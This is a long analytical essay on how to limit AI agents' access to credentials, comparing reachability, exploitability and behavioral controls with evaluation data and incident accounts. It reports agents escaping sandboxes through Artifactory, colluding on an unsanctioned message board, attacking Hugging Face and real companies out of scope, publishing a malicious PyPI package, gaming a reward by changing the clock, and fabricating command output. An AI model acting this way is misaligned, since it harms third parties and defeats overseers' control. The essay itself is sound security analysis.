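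The measures differ on obstacles that only take effort to overcome, such as a token hidden among a million lines of log output. On these, TrustedSec is close to the other camp. It thinks organizations are in trouble if their security depends on complexity, undocumented settings and an attacker "eventually getting frustrated", and it advises them to limit what one foothold can reach. It also concedes that few companies have a single consistent barrier. Most have years of overlapping products, with exceptions for old systems and rules that one department enforces while another only records violations.

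The strongest version of the exploitability position therefore no longer counts tedium as a protection. Under this version, a company can still reasonably count barriers that work most of the time, even though a strict reachability limit ignores them. To do so, the company must know how often they work.

### Scoring flaws by what attackers do

Defenders have a large body of data on how exploitable software flaws are in practice. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a published flaw within 30 days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains a catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, which lists a flaw only after attackers have begun using it, as CrowdStrike explains.

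The data support the view that most weaknesses go unused. *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, by Empirical Security, which develops the EPSS model, reports that attackers exploit about 12,000 flaws in a month, or about 5% of the roughly 239,000 published flaws with severity scores. The common rule of fixing every flaw with a severity of 7 or more out of 10 can mean acting on over half of all published flaws, according to *Latest version of the industry's leading exploitation prediction model*, a press release carried by the radio station KBEW 98 Country.

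In 2026 defenders responded to more capable AI by relying on these estimates more. According to the press release, the developers trained version 5 of EPSS partly "with the Mythos crisis in mind", after Anthropic's model raised fears of a flood of new exploits. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* (2026) gives the new version a score of 0.633, up from 0.514, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. According to the news aggregator ThreatCluster, Anthropic advised organizations to patch everything in the CISA catalog first and then whatever exceeds a chosen EPSS score. The order of repairs matters more when flaws arrive faster than anyone can patch them.

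The scores can lag behind attacks, however. Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* followed 22 of the 122 flaws that CISA added to its catalog between October 2025 and March 2026. The median score moved 121 times as much after the listing, when the attacks were public knowledge, as before it. Nucleus sells vulnerability management software, and its sample was small and predates version 5 of EPSS.

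A more basic difficulty with permission paths is that EPSS and the CISA catalog cover only published software flaws. XM Cyber's *Navigating the Paths of Risk* (2024) found that such flaws made up less than 1% of the exposures in its customers' networks, and 11% of those affecting critical assets. Neither EPSS nor the catalog has a score for a deployment token in a build log, so a company that wants to limit its assistant's credential by exploitability has to estimate p for each step without the data that make the method work for software.

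### How often somebody would notice

Detection seems to be the hardest barrier for a searcher that can retry with little effort to defeat, because each trial is another chance to be noticed. Suppose that chance is 1% per trial. The probability that 100 trials all go unnoticed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the probability of being noticed at least once is about 63%. With 459 trials, it reaches 99%. Working faster doesn't help the searcher, since the result depends on the number of trials.

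This is a good objection to the earlier model of the search, which assumed no risk of detection. But 100 trials was that model's worst case for a path where the system confirms each step. The average search needs about 53 trials and has roughly a 40% chance of being detected, so the searcher will probably reach the database unnoticed.

The calculation also treats the trials as independent, but companies often watch some systems and neglect others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that anyone monitors the build server. If someone does, each trial has a 2% chance of being noticed, and otherwise it has none. The average is still 1% per trial, but the chance that anyone notices at least one of 100 trials falls to 43%, and no number of trials can raise it above 50%.

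Then someone has to act on the alert. If a person who takes 15 minutes per trial sets off an alarm halfway through 100 trials, the company has over twelve hours to respond before the last trial. If an agent takes ten seconds per trial, the company has about eight minutes. An automatic lockout is fast enough, but an analyst who reads the alerts every morning isn't. Saltzer and Schroeder also worried about relying on records of a break-in, because a clever intruder in a computer may be able to erase the traces, whereas a thief who forces a padlocked cabinet leaves damage that the owner will see.

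The deterrence part of the reply probably doesn't carry over to agents. A criminal who expects to be caught may never start, but the build assistant has no career or liberty to lose, so monitoring protects the database from it only by interrupting it in time. There may also be little to interrupt. If the log includes the server's address beside the token, the assistant could get in on its first try, with no failed logins for anyone to notice.

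### Estimates that expire

People who favor reachability object that an estimate of exploitability describes past attackers and can become wrong without any change in the system. BloodHound is the clearest case. Work that took Robbins two and a half weeks, which would be about 100 working hours, took one hour after the program was published. Its publication didn't change the accounts or permissions on any network it worked on.

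The attackers change too. Half of the ten most active ransomware groups in TrendAI's *2026 Cyber Risk Report* (2026) were new to the list, and the top group went from 92 declared victims in 2024 to 1,262 in 2025. TrendAI, the security business of Trend Micro, concludes that defenses built around known groups will always lag, and that companies should reduce the underlying exposures no matter who is exploiting them.

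Estimates of what AI can do have gone out of date even faster. Soon after the July 2026 intrusion, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reassured defenders that the strongest models solved only about 10–20% of tasks on tests such as ExploitGym. OpenAI's report the following month implied that 78% of ExploitGym's tasks had each been solved by at least one model. This is a looser measure because it pools every model's successes, but anyone who had based p on the lower figure would have had to reconsider it within weeks.

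Defenders of exploitability can answer that permission graphs also go out of date. If someone prints a new token in a log or adds a group to a server, the reachable set computed yesterday is wrong. That is true, but the company makes those changes itself and can check for them, while it gets no notice when a stranger writes a better search tool.

It is more useful to ask which decisions would stay the same if the estimate were wrong. If a path leads to something worth $5,000 and would cost $10,000 a year to cut, the company should leave it alone even if it expects an intruder to complete it every year. Advances in AI don't change that unless they also make the loss larger or the repair cheaper. The decision about the customer database depends more on the estimate. Suppose the company puts p, the yearly chance that an intruder completes the path, at 0.1%. That is well under the 0.5% at which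 the repair pays for itself, so the company leaves the backup password where it is. If agents make the path ten times as likely to be completed, p rises to 1%, and the repair becomes worth making under the company's own rule even though the company has changed nothing.

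## The case for limiting what agents do

People who hold a third position think an agent's behavior and the checks on its actions matter more than what it could reach. The invented company could then leave the build assistant's credential unchanged. It would train and instruct the assistant to work only on its builds, and a person or another program would review any unusual step before it ran.

### The comparison with employees

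Most companies already treat their staff roughly this way. A payroll clerk can look up a colleague's salary, and many ordinary users have a path to something valuable. Employers tolerate much of this excess access because they also rely on training, instructions, review of important decisions, and the threat of dismissal or prosecution.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, want companies to be able to trust Codex agents with "the same level of permissions as employees". They wrote in April that this wasn't yet possible but might be as soon as late 2026.

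Agents are in some ways easier to supervise than people. A company can run a model through thousands of tests before giving it a credential, and software can check each command before it runs. But the comparison fails in at least three ways.

One reason to limit what agents do is that copies of a model can share a fault. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, each with an independent 1% chance of misusing their access this year. It should expect about ten cases, and 100 would be extremely unlikely. Now suppose it runs 1,000 copies of one model, and there is a 1% chance that training has left the model with a habit of trying every credential it finds. The expected number of cases is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. Real copies fall between these two examples because their tasks and instructions differ.

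Agents also work in parallel and can influence one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examines the July 2026 intrusion. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. This rate can't be generalized to the model, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and these had already started communicating without permission. Some agents refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped over doubts about authorization, then continued when another agent told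 it to go ahead.

Finally, agents face no real equivalent of the threat of dismissal. METR found agents running experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with the one mainly responsible, but there is little reason to think this prospect deters an agent.

### What known behavior can rule out

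The third position has some support in Miller's work on authority, where known behavior can justify a tighter limit than the permission graph alone. He put the relevant sets in order:

actual authority ⊆ behavior-based bound ⊆ graph-based bound

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. Nobody can generally calculate actual authority, because it depends on what all the other programs do. The graph-based bound corresponds to the reachable set. The behavior-based bound uses what is known about some of the programs and ignores the rest. For the build assistant, the bounds would be:

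| What the company relies on | What the assistant might reach |
|---|---|
| The permission graph alone | Source code, test results, log, build server, customer database |
| The build server keeps jobs away from stored passwords | Source code, test results, log, build server |
| The assistant never uses a token it finds | Source code, test results, log |

Miller requires that a behavior-based bound be safe, meaning that it includes everything the program could affect. The second row meets this condition if the server's code does what the company thinks it does. In Miller's examples, simple programs enforce limits on other programs, which can be arbitrarily complicated and untrustworthy. In the third row, the company instead relies on the complicated program to restrain itself.

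### Measured behavior

Nobody can currently prove from a trained model's weights that it will never use a stray token, so developers measure its behavior instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, informed by the Hugging Face intrusion, of whether models exceed their scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went outside the permitted target in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

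A test that finds no failures is stronger evidence when it includes more trials. If a model fails at a true rate q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, so a model with no failures in 1,000 trials could still have a failure rate of 0.3%. At that rate, an assistant that handled 10,000 builds a year would try the token about 30 times a year.

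Even this calculation is valid only if the trials resemble the work agents actually do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should also consider the remaining failures and the evidence that models notice when they are being evaluated.

To rely on the third row, the company would want tests built from its own failing builds, with working tokens in the logs and some text planted by outsiders. It would also need evidence that the assistant behaves the same way when its inputs don't look like a test, and it would have to repeat the tests whenever the model, its instructions or its tools changed. Even then, the tests would only measure a rate. A low rate could justify a lower estimate of p, the chance that someone completes the path, but the customer database would still be in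 the reachable set, which is what Miller's bound describes.

Defenders of the third position could fairly object that hardly anyone proves the build server's code correct either. The difference is partly one of degree. But engineers can inspect and correct the rule that keeps jobs away from passwords, while a model's restraint may depend on how someone words the task.

### Training, instructions, review and approval

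Developers combine several measures to restrain agents. The earliest is training, which can also reward agents for overstepping their limits. In one case OpenAI found, an agent had to give a post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gained administrative control of its environment, changed the time and received a reward for it. OpenAI is now training models to stay within their task and permissions even when they come across exposed credentials. It also rewards them for asking for clarification or stopping safely when a task is broken.

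System instructions are standing directions an agent receives with each task. In Codex, they tell the agent to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. They can be changed quickly, but like training, they only influence what the agent tries to do.

A third measure is to review actions that need elevated permission. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands. When it asks to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent considers the user's intent and the likely harm, then approves or refuses. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial examples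 in which agents did more than the user wanted.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* notes that the reviewer judges only requests to cross the boundary, so the build assistant would read the log without review. Presenting the token to the build server would normally trigger a review, unless the company had put the server inside the boundary for convenience.

Anthropic has a similar system for its own coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident very like the imaginary one. An agent met an authentication error and began searching its environment for other tokens without asking. When Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real actions in which agents had overstepped, the reviewer missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly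 treated something the user had said as consent. The reviewer's stricter first stage alone missed only 6.6%, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the full system.

Human approval works badly as a safeguard when people have to give it constantly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment, Anthropic replaced one request in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the automated reviewer caught 89%. Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests caught about 5%.

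Anthropic sells the automated reviewer, and the testers weren't protecting their own systems. Engineers with something at stake might do better. Humans caught six of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed, so the experiment also gives little support for just adding a person as a second check. People may be more useful on larger, less frequent decisions, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

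### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

The most striking evidence for the third position is OpenAI's preliminary finding, mentioned earlier, that Codex's setup could cut agents' tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems more than 100-fold. OpenAI created the evaluation after the July intrusion, using ExploitGym's hacking tasks. The evaluation compared the short, generic instructions OpenAI uses to evaluate research models with Codex's production instructions and harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. OpenAI elsewhere attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT harness. OpenAI separately tested the action reviewer on records of the intrusion and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

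If the result holds up, a company can greatly change an agent's conduct without changing any permissions. But the result is a ratio, so the remaining risk depends on the baseline. A hundredfold reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. The comparison also changed the harness and the instructions together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. And it covers only hacking tasks, some of them apparently impossible. A broken build may affect an agent's conduct differently, so the reduction there could be larger or smaller.

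The result also does not cover agents run by attackers, who choose their own model, harness and instructions. Only controls outside those agents, such as the ones on the build server, would apply.

### Rare failures and useful access

People who favor reachability limits object that even a rare failure can do a lot of damage when a credential gives access to a lot. If, for illustration, the build assistant handled 10,000 builds a year and tried the token in 1% of them, it would make 100 attempts a year. Better instructions that cut this a hundredfold would leave one attempt a year. A reviewer that misses 17% of such attempts would let through 0.17 a year, or about one every six years.

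If each of those led to the full $2 million loss assumed earlier, the expected cost would be $340,000 a year, while keeping the backup password off the build server costs $10,000. An assistant that opens a customer record to fix a test would probably do much less harm than a thief, but removing the password would still pay for itself if an average incident cost more than about $59,000. If the password also gave access to payroll and the source code of every product, each failure could cost far more, even if the assistant behaved no worse.

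The reply is that removing all excess reach may leave an agent unable to do its job. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the wider network breaks the isolation. Tight limits can also protect less than looser ones if people disable them. Trębacz and colleagues found that frustrated users switch the restrictions off or write exceptions so broad that they cover almost any program. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

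This reply is persuasive about the build log, since an assistant that can't read the log can't explain why a build failed. It is much weaker about the token, which the assistant never needed. Revoking the token makes work for the release team but doesn't hinder the assistant. OpenAI also narrowed network access across its research systems after its own incident, rather than relying on conduct alone.

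Access that an agent needs only sometimes is harder to limit. To reproduce a failure, the assistant might have to start a job on the build server, and the same permission would let it start a job that reads the backup password. A reviewer can allow the first job and refuse the second, which a list of permissions can't do. But the reviewer will sometimes be wrong, so the company would have to accept that risk or change the server so that no job can read the password.

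## Whether agents can find and complete long chains

The case for reachability limits depends on agents being able to search a network with little effort and then complete the paths they find. The case for exploitability limits also requires an estimate of how often they succeed. The success rates of 60% and 90% per step in the earlier example were made up, but several groups have published measured rates, mostly from practice networks. Agents have also broken into a few real organizations.

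Finding a path and completing it are separate abilities. To find the build assistant's path, an agent has to notice that the token, the build server and the backup account can be combined, and to complete it, the agent has to get every step to work. Some experiments give the agent much of the path in advance, so they mostly test completion.

### Practice networks

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks whose weaknesses experts have arranged into a chain. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The agent is given initial access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

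In May 2026 AISI reported that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. According to The Decoder, an earlier version of Mythos Preview had also completed it three times. The improvement between versions could be luck, since six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

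Mythos Preview did worse on the seven-step range than on the 32-step one, so the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty. This makes it hard to estimate how likely an agent is to complete the build assistant's path. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completes all of them in 60% of attempts would succeed at each step about 98.4% of the time and complete a five-step path 92% of the time. The same calculation for Cooling Tower, the seven-step range, gives 84% for each step and 42% for a five-step path. The build assistant's steps are probably easier than most of those in either range because none involves a software flaw, but that is a guess.

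The ranges also have no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent is not penalized for setting off an alert, so the results apply to an intruder that nobody is looking for.

The tests could also understate the risk. In the earlier results, the best models averaged about 22 of the 32 steps. A run that stops at step 22 counts as a failure, but on a real network it might already have compromised important machines. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since May. Attackers can download some models and run them without a developer watching. AISI found that recent downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

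AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so an agent that reaches the goal hasn't necessarily followed the intended chain. This is a defect in a test of ability, but an unplanned shortcut to a company's customer database is as bad for the company as the planned route.

### What a larger budget buys

An agent's success also depends on how long its operator lets it work. Testers usually measure this in tokens, meaning the word fragments a model reads and writes, not login tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges. Performance rose log-linearly with the computing power used during the attack, and the researchers saw no plateau.

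Log-linear growth means that each tenfold increase in the token budget adds about the same amount of progress. In an invented example, an agent that completes 12 steps with 10 million tokens and 18 with 100 million should complete about 24 with a billion. Each further step takes more tokens than the last, but there is no obvious budget at which the agent stops improving.

Older models did stop improving as their budgets grew. AISI explains that they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long tasks, so a larger budget mostly added expense. Since November 2025, it has found that recent models can productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's advice to interpret any estimate of a model's cyber risk alongside the budget used to produce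 it.

This complicates an exploitability limit, because a company's estimate of p, the chance that someone completes a path, has to include a guess about how many tokens an intruder will use. But the company sets the budget for its own agent. A build assistant limited to a million tokens can explore much less than an agent with 100 million, though the cap gives little protection on a path that takes only a few commands.

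### A laboratory full of planted weaknesses

*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) tested agents on GOAD, a practice network that runs Active Directory, the Microsoft account system that BloodHound maps. GOAD has five Windows servers in three domains, which are groups of accounts and machines under common administration, and its makers deliberately filled it with weaknesses. Each run began with an ordinary user's name and password, and the goal was to take control of all three domains.

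The models worked inside NeuroSploit, a harness that dos Santos develops. It gives a model written instructions for 22 specialist roles and seven playbooks for multi-stage attacks, and it checks the evidence for each step before allowing the next. Nine models had three runs each, with a limit of eight hours and no human help. For comparison, dos Santos gave three of them the same tools and a description of the network, but no harness.

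| Model | Attack stages completed with harness | Without harness | Time to control all domains, with harness | Commands with correct syntax on first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | not tested | 118 minutes | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 25% | 134 minutes | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2% | 14.3% | 152 minutes | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.7% | 8.6% | 182 minutes | 64% |

The last column roughly measures reliability at a single step. At these rates, Opus 4.6 would get five commands in a row right on the first try about 11% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra about 86%. Yet Opus 4.6 completed nearly 92% of the stages, because it could usually see that a command had failed and correct it. Opus 4.6 mainly needed more time, which supports the earlier point about how much immediate feedback helps a searcher.

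The harness made more difference than the choice of model. Without it, Opus 4.8 completed a quarter of the stages and never attempted some kinds of attack. The playbooks already contained the usual order of the steps, so a person had done part of the search before the run began. The comparison would be more informative if it included GPT-6 Astra without the harness. A benchmark by Ridge Security, which sells a similar product, also suggests that the harness matters more than the model. ReversingLabs' *Why the smartest LLMs are not-so-smart pen testers* reports that, inside Ridge's harness, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 63% coverage at $217 a run, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 52% for about $5.

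The NeuroSploit runs cost between about $72 and $125 each. At the price dos Santos paid for Opus 4.8, roughly $8 per million tokens, a run of 100 million tokens would cost about $800. If three runs in ten succeeded, each success would cost about $2,700. Twenty hours of a junior tester's time at $150 an hour, the rate dos Santos assumes, would cost $3,000. This comparison is loose because models differ in price, but it suggests that agents aren't yet far cheaper than people on the longest chains. Either sum is small compared with the value of a $2 million customer database, but too high for a path to something worth $1,000.

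### What a laboratory like GOAD can't show

GOAD's creators built every path in it deliberately, so the experiment can't show how often real companies have such paths, or how much time an agent would waste in a network where most leads are dead ends. XM Cyber found that about three quarters of exposures were dead ends, which suggests that the waste could be large.

GOAD has also been public since 2023, so models may have seen solutions to it in training. This is a known problem with practice targets. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 81 papers, describes one benchmark, CTFusion, whose developers detected 71 cases of memorization. Success fell by 29% after they removed the effect of memorization.

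Nobody defended GOAD either. dos Santos expects that success rates would almost certainly be lower against a company with a security team watching. The runs without the harness provide some evidence for this, since Opus 4.8 made four rounds of password guesses that would have locked accounts in a real company. In a 2025 test in the survey, every agent scored zero on tasks behind a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests. Newer models might do better.

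There are also reasons to be cautious about the numbers. dos Santos was testing his own program, and the paper gives the number of runs without the harness as nine in one place and 27 in another. For the most destructive techniques, NeuroSploit showed that it could take the final step but did not take it. dos Santos acknowledges that the coverage figures for these techniques measure reachability rather than completed exploitation. Stopping there is sensible in a safety test, but anyone who used the figures to estimate practical exploitability would partly be measuring reachability.

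### What agents add to graph search

BloodHound, an ordinary program, could already find the shortest path through a network's accounts. NeuroSploit's agents ran it at the start of an attack and chose their next steps from the results, so BloodHound still did much of the searching for paths made of group memberships and administrator rights.

Programs without a language model can also plan attacks of a more varied kind. The survey by He and colleagues includes ChainReactor, a tool for privilege escalation that uses a classical planner. Such a planner starts with a list of facts and a list of possible actions. Each action has conditions that must hold before it and results that hold after it, and the planner searches for a sequence that leads to the goal. For the build assistant's company, one action might be:

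- **Action:** start a job on the build server
- **Condition:** the actor has a working deployment token
- **Result:** the actor can run code on the build server

With four or five such actions, a planner could find the route to the customer database almost instantly. But somebody would first have to enter the fact that the build log contains a working token, which nobody in the invented company has noticed.

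A language model can supply an arrow missing from a permission graph by reading text such as logs. NeuroSploit's agents found a password that someone had typed into an account's description, and others in scripts on shared folders. A graph contains the arrows for these passwords only if someone has read the text and worked out what each password opens. In CHECKMATE, another system in the survey, a language model translates the output of network scans into facts, and a planner puts the steps in order. A defender could use the same arrangement to find missing arrows before an intruder does.

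Agents can also change course when an approach fails, although not always well. In the runs without a harness, dos Santos counted 28 occasions when a model kept repeating a failing approach, once for 47 turns. NeuroSploit dealt with this by having the harness control when the model switched attacks. When one of Opus 4.6's attacks failed, the harness moved the model to a different attack and later returned it to the first, which succeeded on the second attempt.

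The third contribution is carrying out the steps. Earlier tools could already do this for familiar steps in Active Directory, but an agent can attempt one that no programmer has automated, such as working out what kind of server a stray token belongs to. However, in 39 cases, a model without the harness reported command output that it had made up or embellished. Such false reports can lead an agent to follow a path that doesn't exist, a mistake that a graph search doesn't make.

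### Real networks

In July 2026, AISI had several leading models look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud platform, which was not built for practice. The models worked on a staging copy, a duplicate used for testing, with the same detection systems as the live version. AISI reports that every model found something worth fixing. Some of the work involved combining several techniques into one attack, as in the ranges.

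Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the systems of three organizations while taking hacking tests. Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude started with no credentials for any of the organizations.

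In the first incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target, so it attacked the real company instead in four runs. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it continued the attack after recognizing that the system was real.

In another incident, an internal research model also failed to reach its target and scanned about 9,000 others. After finding credentials on an exposed page, it used well-known techniques to break into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real and had nothing to do with the test.

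Claude Mythos 5 took the least direct route. It found that a fictional company's setup instructions named a software package that didn't exist, so it decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Publishing required an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. Mythos 5 tried several ways to pay for a number, failed, and then found an email provider that didn't require one. Over about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company.

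When Mythos 5 published the package, it didn't know the security company existed. A graph of the company's own accounts would have missed this path unless it included an arrow from anyone who can publish on PyPI to the company's scanner. That arrow is easy to draw in hindsight, but a full reachability analysis might have to start that far outside a company to include it.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found intrusions in six. These figures don't give a success rate, because most runs gave Claude no reason to attack a real system, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts on real systems failed. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion, although PyPI's security systems removed the package.

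### Cathedral's twelve hours

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems under a program that invites outsiders to look for flaws. Chowdhary (2026) writes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through ordinary software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said that the agents never reached customer conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

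The twelve-hour figure probably understates how long the search took. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, then gave up and turned to the business software. If so, the twelve hours cover only the route that worked. It is also unclear whether Cathedral's agents or its staff decided to change targets, which affects how much of the finding can be credited to the agents.

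The network was defended, and Anthropic said that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. By then the agents had read the internal messages.

Cathedral, which sells security tools, presents the intrusion as a national warning. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications and broke the program's rules. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, read Cathedral's draft report at the *Washington Post*'s request. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Post*'s story, Stamos thought the researchers had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. Neither company has named the software or the flaws, so outsiders cannot tell how many steps the intrusion took.

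### Long chains and short ones

The best evidence that agents can complete long chains therefore comes from ranges without defenders, and the intrusions mostly relied on simpler methods. Anthropic says that its models used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. The research model scanned 9,000 targets until it found an easy one. An agent that can try thousands of targets with little effort seldom has to follow a long chain inside any of them. This fits XM Cyber's finding that most critical assets were within three hops of an intruder's first foothold.

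Persistent agents don't always get in, though. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations and succeeded in only a small number of cases, with little human involvement. Stronger models would presumably do better now, but this is one of the few real-world cases with even an approximate count of the failures.

Detection gives intruders another reason to prefer short paths. Suppose that each step has a 5% chance of alerting someone who stops the attack in time. An agent would then get through five steps without being stopped 77% of the time, but through 32 steps only 19% of the time. At that rate, an agent that completes The Last Ones in 60% of attempts without monitoring would complete it in about 12%. These numbers are invented and treat the steps as independent, but moderate monitoring should still reduce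 success on long chains far more than on short ones.

The build assistant is five steps from the database and can't choose an easier starting point. Moderate monitoring can miss a chain that short. Agents instructed to attack practice networks have completed considerably longer chains. Among real intrusions, the one at Hugging Face probably comes closest to those chains, and OpenAI has published the steps.

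## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a permission path

When the intrusion began, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The other was a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to find out the most the models could do. The agents also ran without the system instructions and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products, and nobody directed their individual steps.

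The agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold material that would help them pass the test. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the main account from the victim's side, Hugging Face concluded, mostly from the agents' commands, that they had come to steal the solutions. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints the report's summary.

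METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, found a less direct aim. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the "flag", the secret text that proves a task is done. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. METR's explanation is probably the better one, since METR had evidence that Hugging Face lacked.

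The agents were insiders at OpenAI because it had given them their access, but they were outside attackers at Hugging Face. Whether limiting credentials would have helped therefore depends on which company sets the limit.

### From a package service to the internet

OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to have no direct internet connection. To install software, they could fetch packages from Artifactory, a program made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy, which could make internet requests on the agents' behalf.

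Artifactory had already failed as a barrier on June 26, when agents in an earlier ExploitGym run used a flaw in it to turn an ordinary credential, which many agents shared, into an administrator's. An alert the next day led staff to the evaluation, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it. On July 4 the agents' heavy use brought Artifactory down. OpenAI then removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the parts of Artifactory it knew were vulnerable, and resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.

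By the next day, agents had found another way out. They were also leaving one another messages in the names of Artifactory's directories, much as agents had left notes in files there during training in May. One agent gained root access (full administrative control) to the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent exploited Artifactory instead.

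The agents then needed a base outside OpenAI and found one on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal's chief technology officer said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that a customer had published an application that let anyone on the internet run code without logging in. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates the first recovered command with root access there to 04:01 UTC on July 9. The agents used this machine to relay traffic and store files, although it had no direct network route to Hugging Face's internal systems.

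On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, then posted the credentials on the message board. The accounts belonged to ordinary users. They let the agents upload datasets but gave no access to the company's internal systems.

Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets automatically, using many copies of a program called a worker. Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that used a flaw in the loading software to make a worker return some of its private files. These contained cloud keys and a database password that never expired. Later that day, agents used a second flaw in the same software to run their own code on a worker.

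### From one worker to several clusters

The workers run on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine is a node, and each program runs in a pod, which is one container or a small group of them. The separation between pods is supposed to limit what an intruder can do after taking over one.

Kubernetes gives every pod an access token by default. According to Delinea's reconstruction of the intrusion from Hugging Face's timeline, the agents read a worker's token at 10:10 UTC on July 11. They also obtained the node's credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, which supplies each machine with its identity. Hugging Face hadn't blocked pods from using that service.

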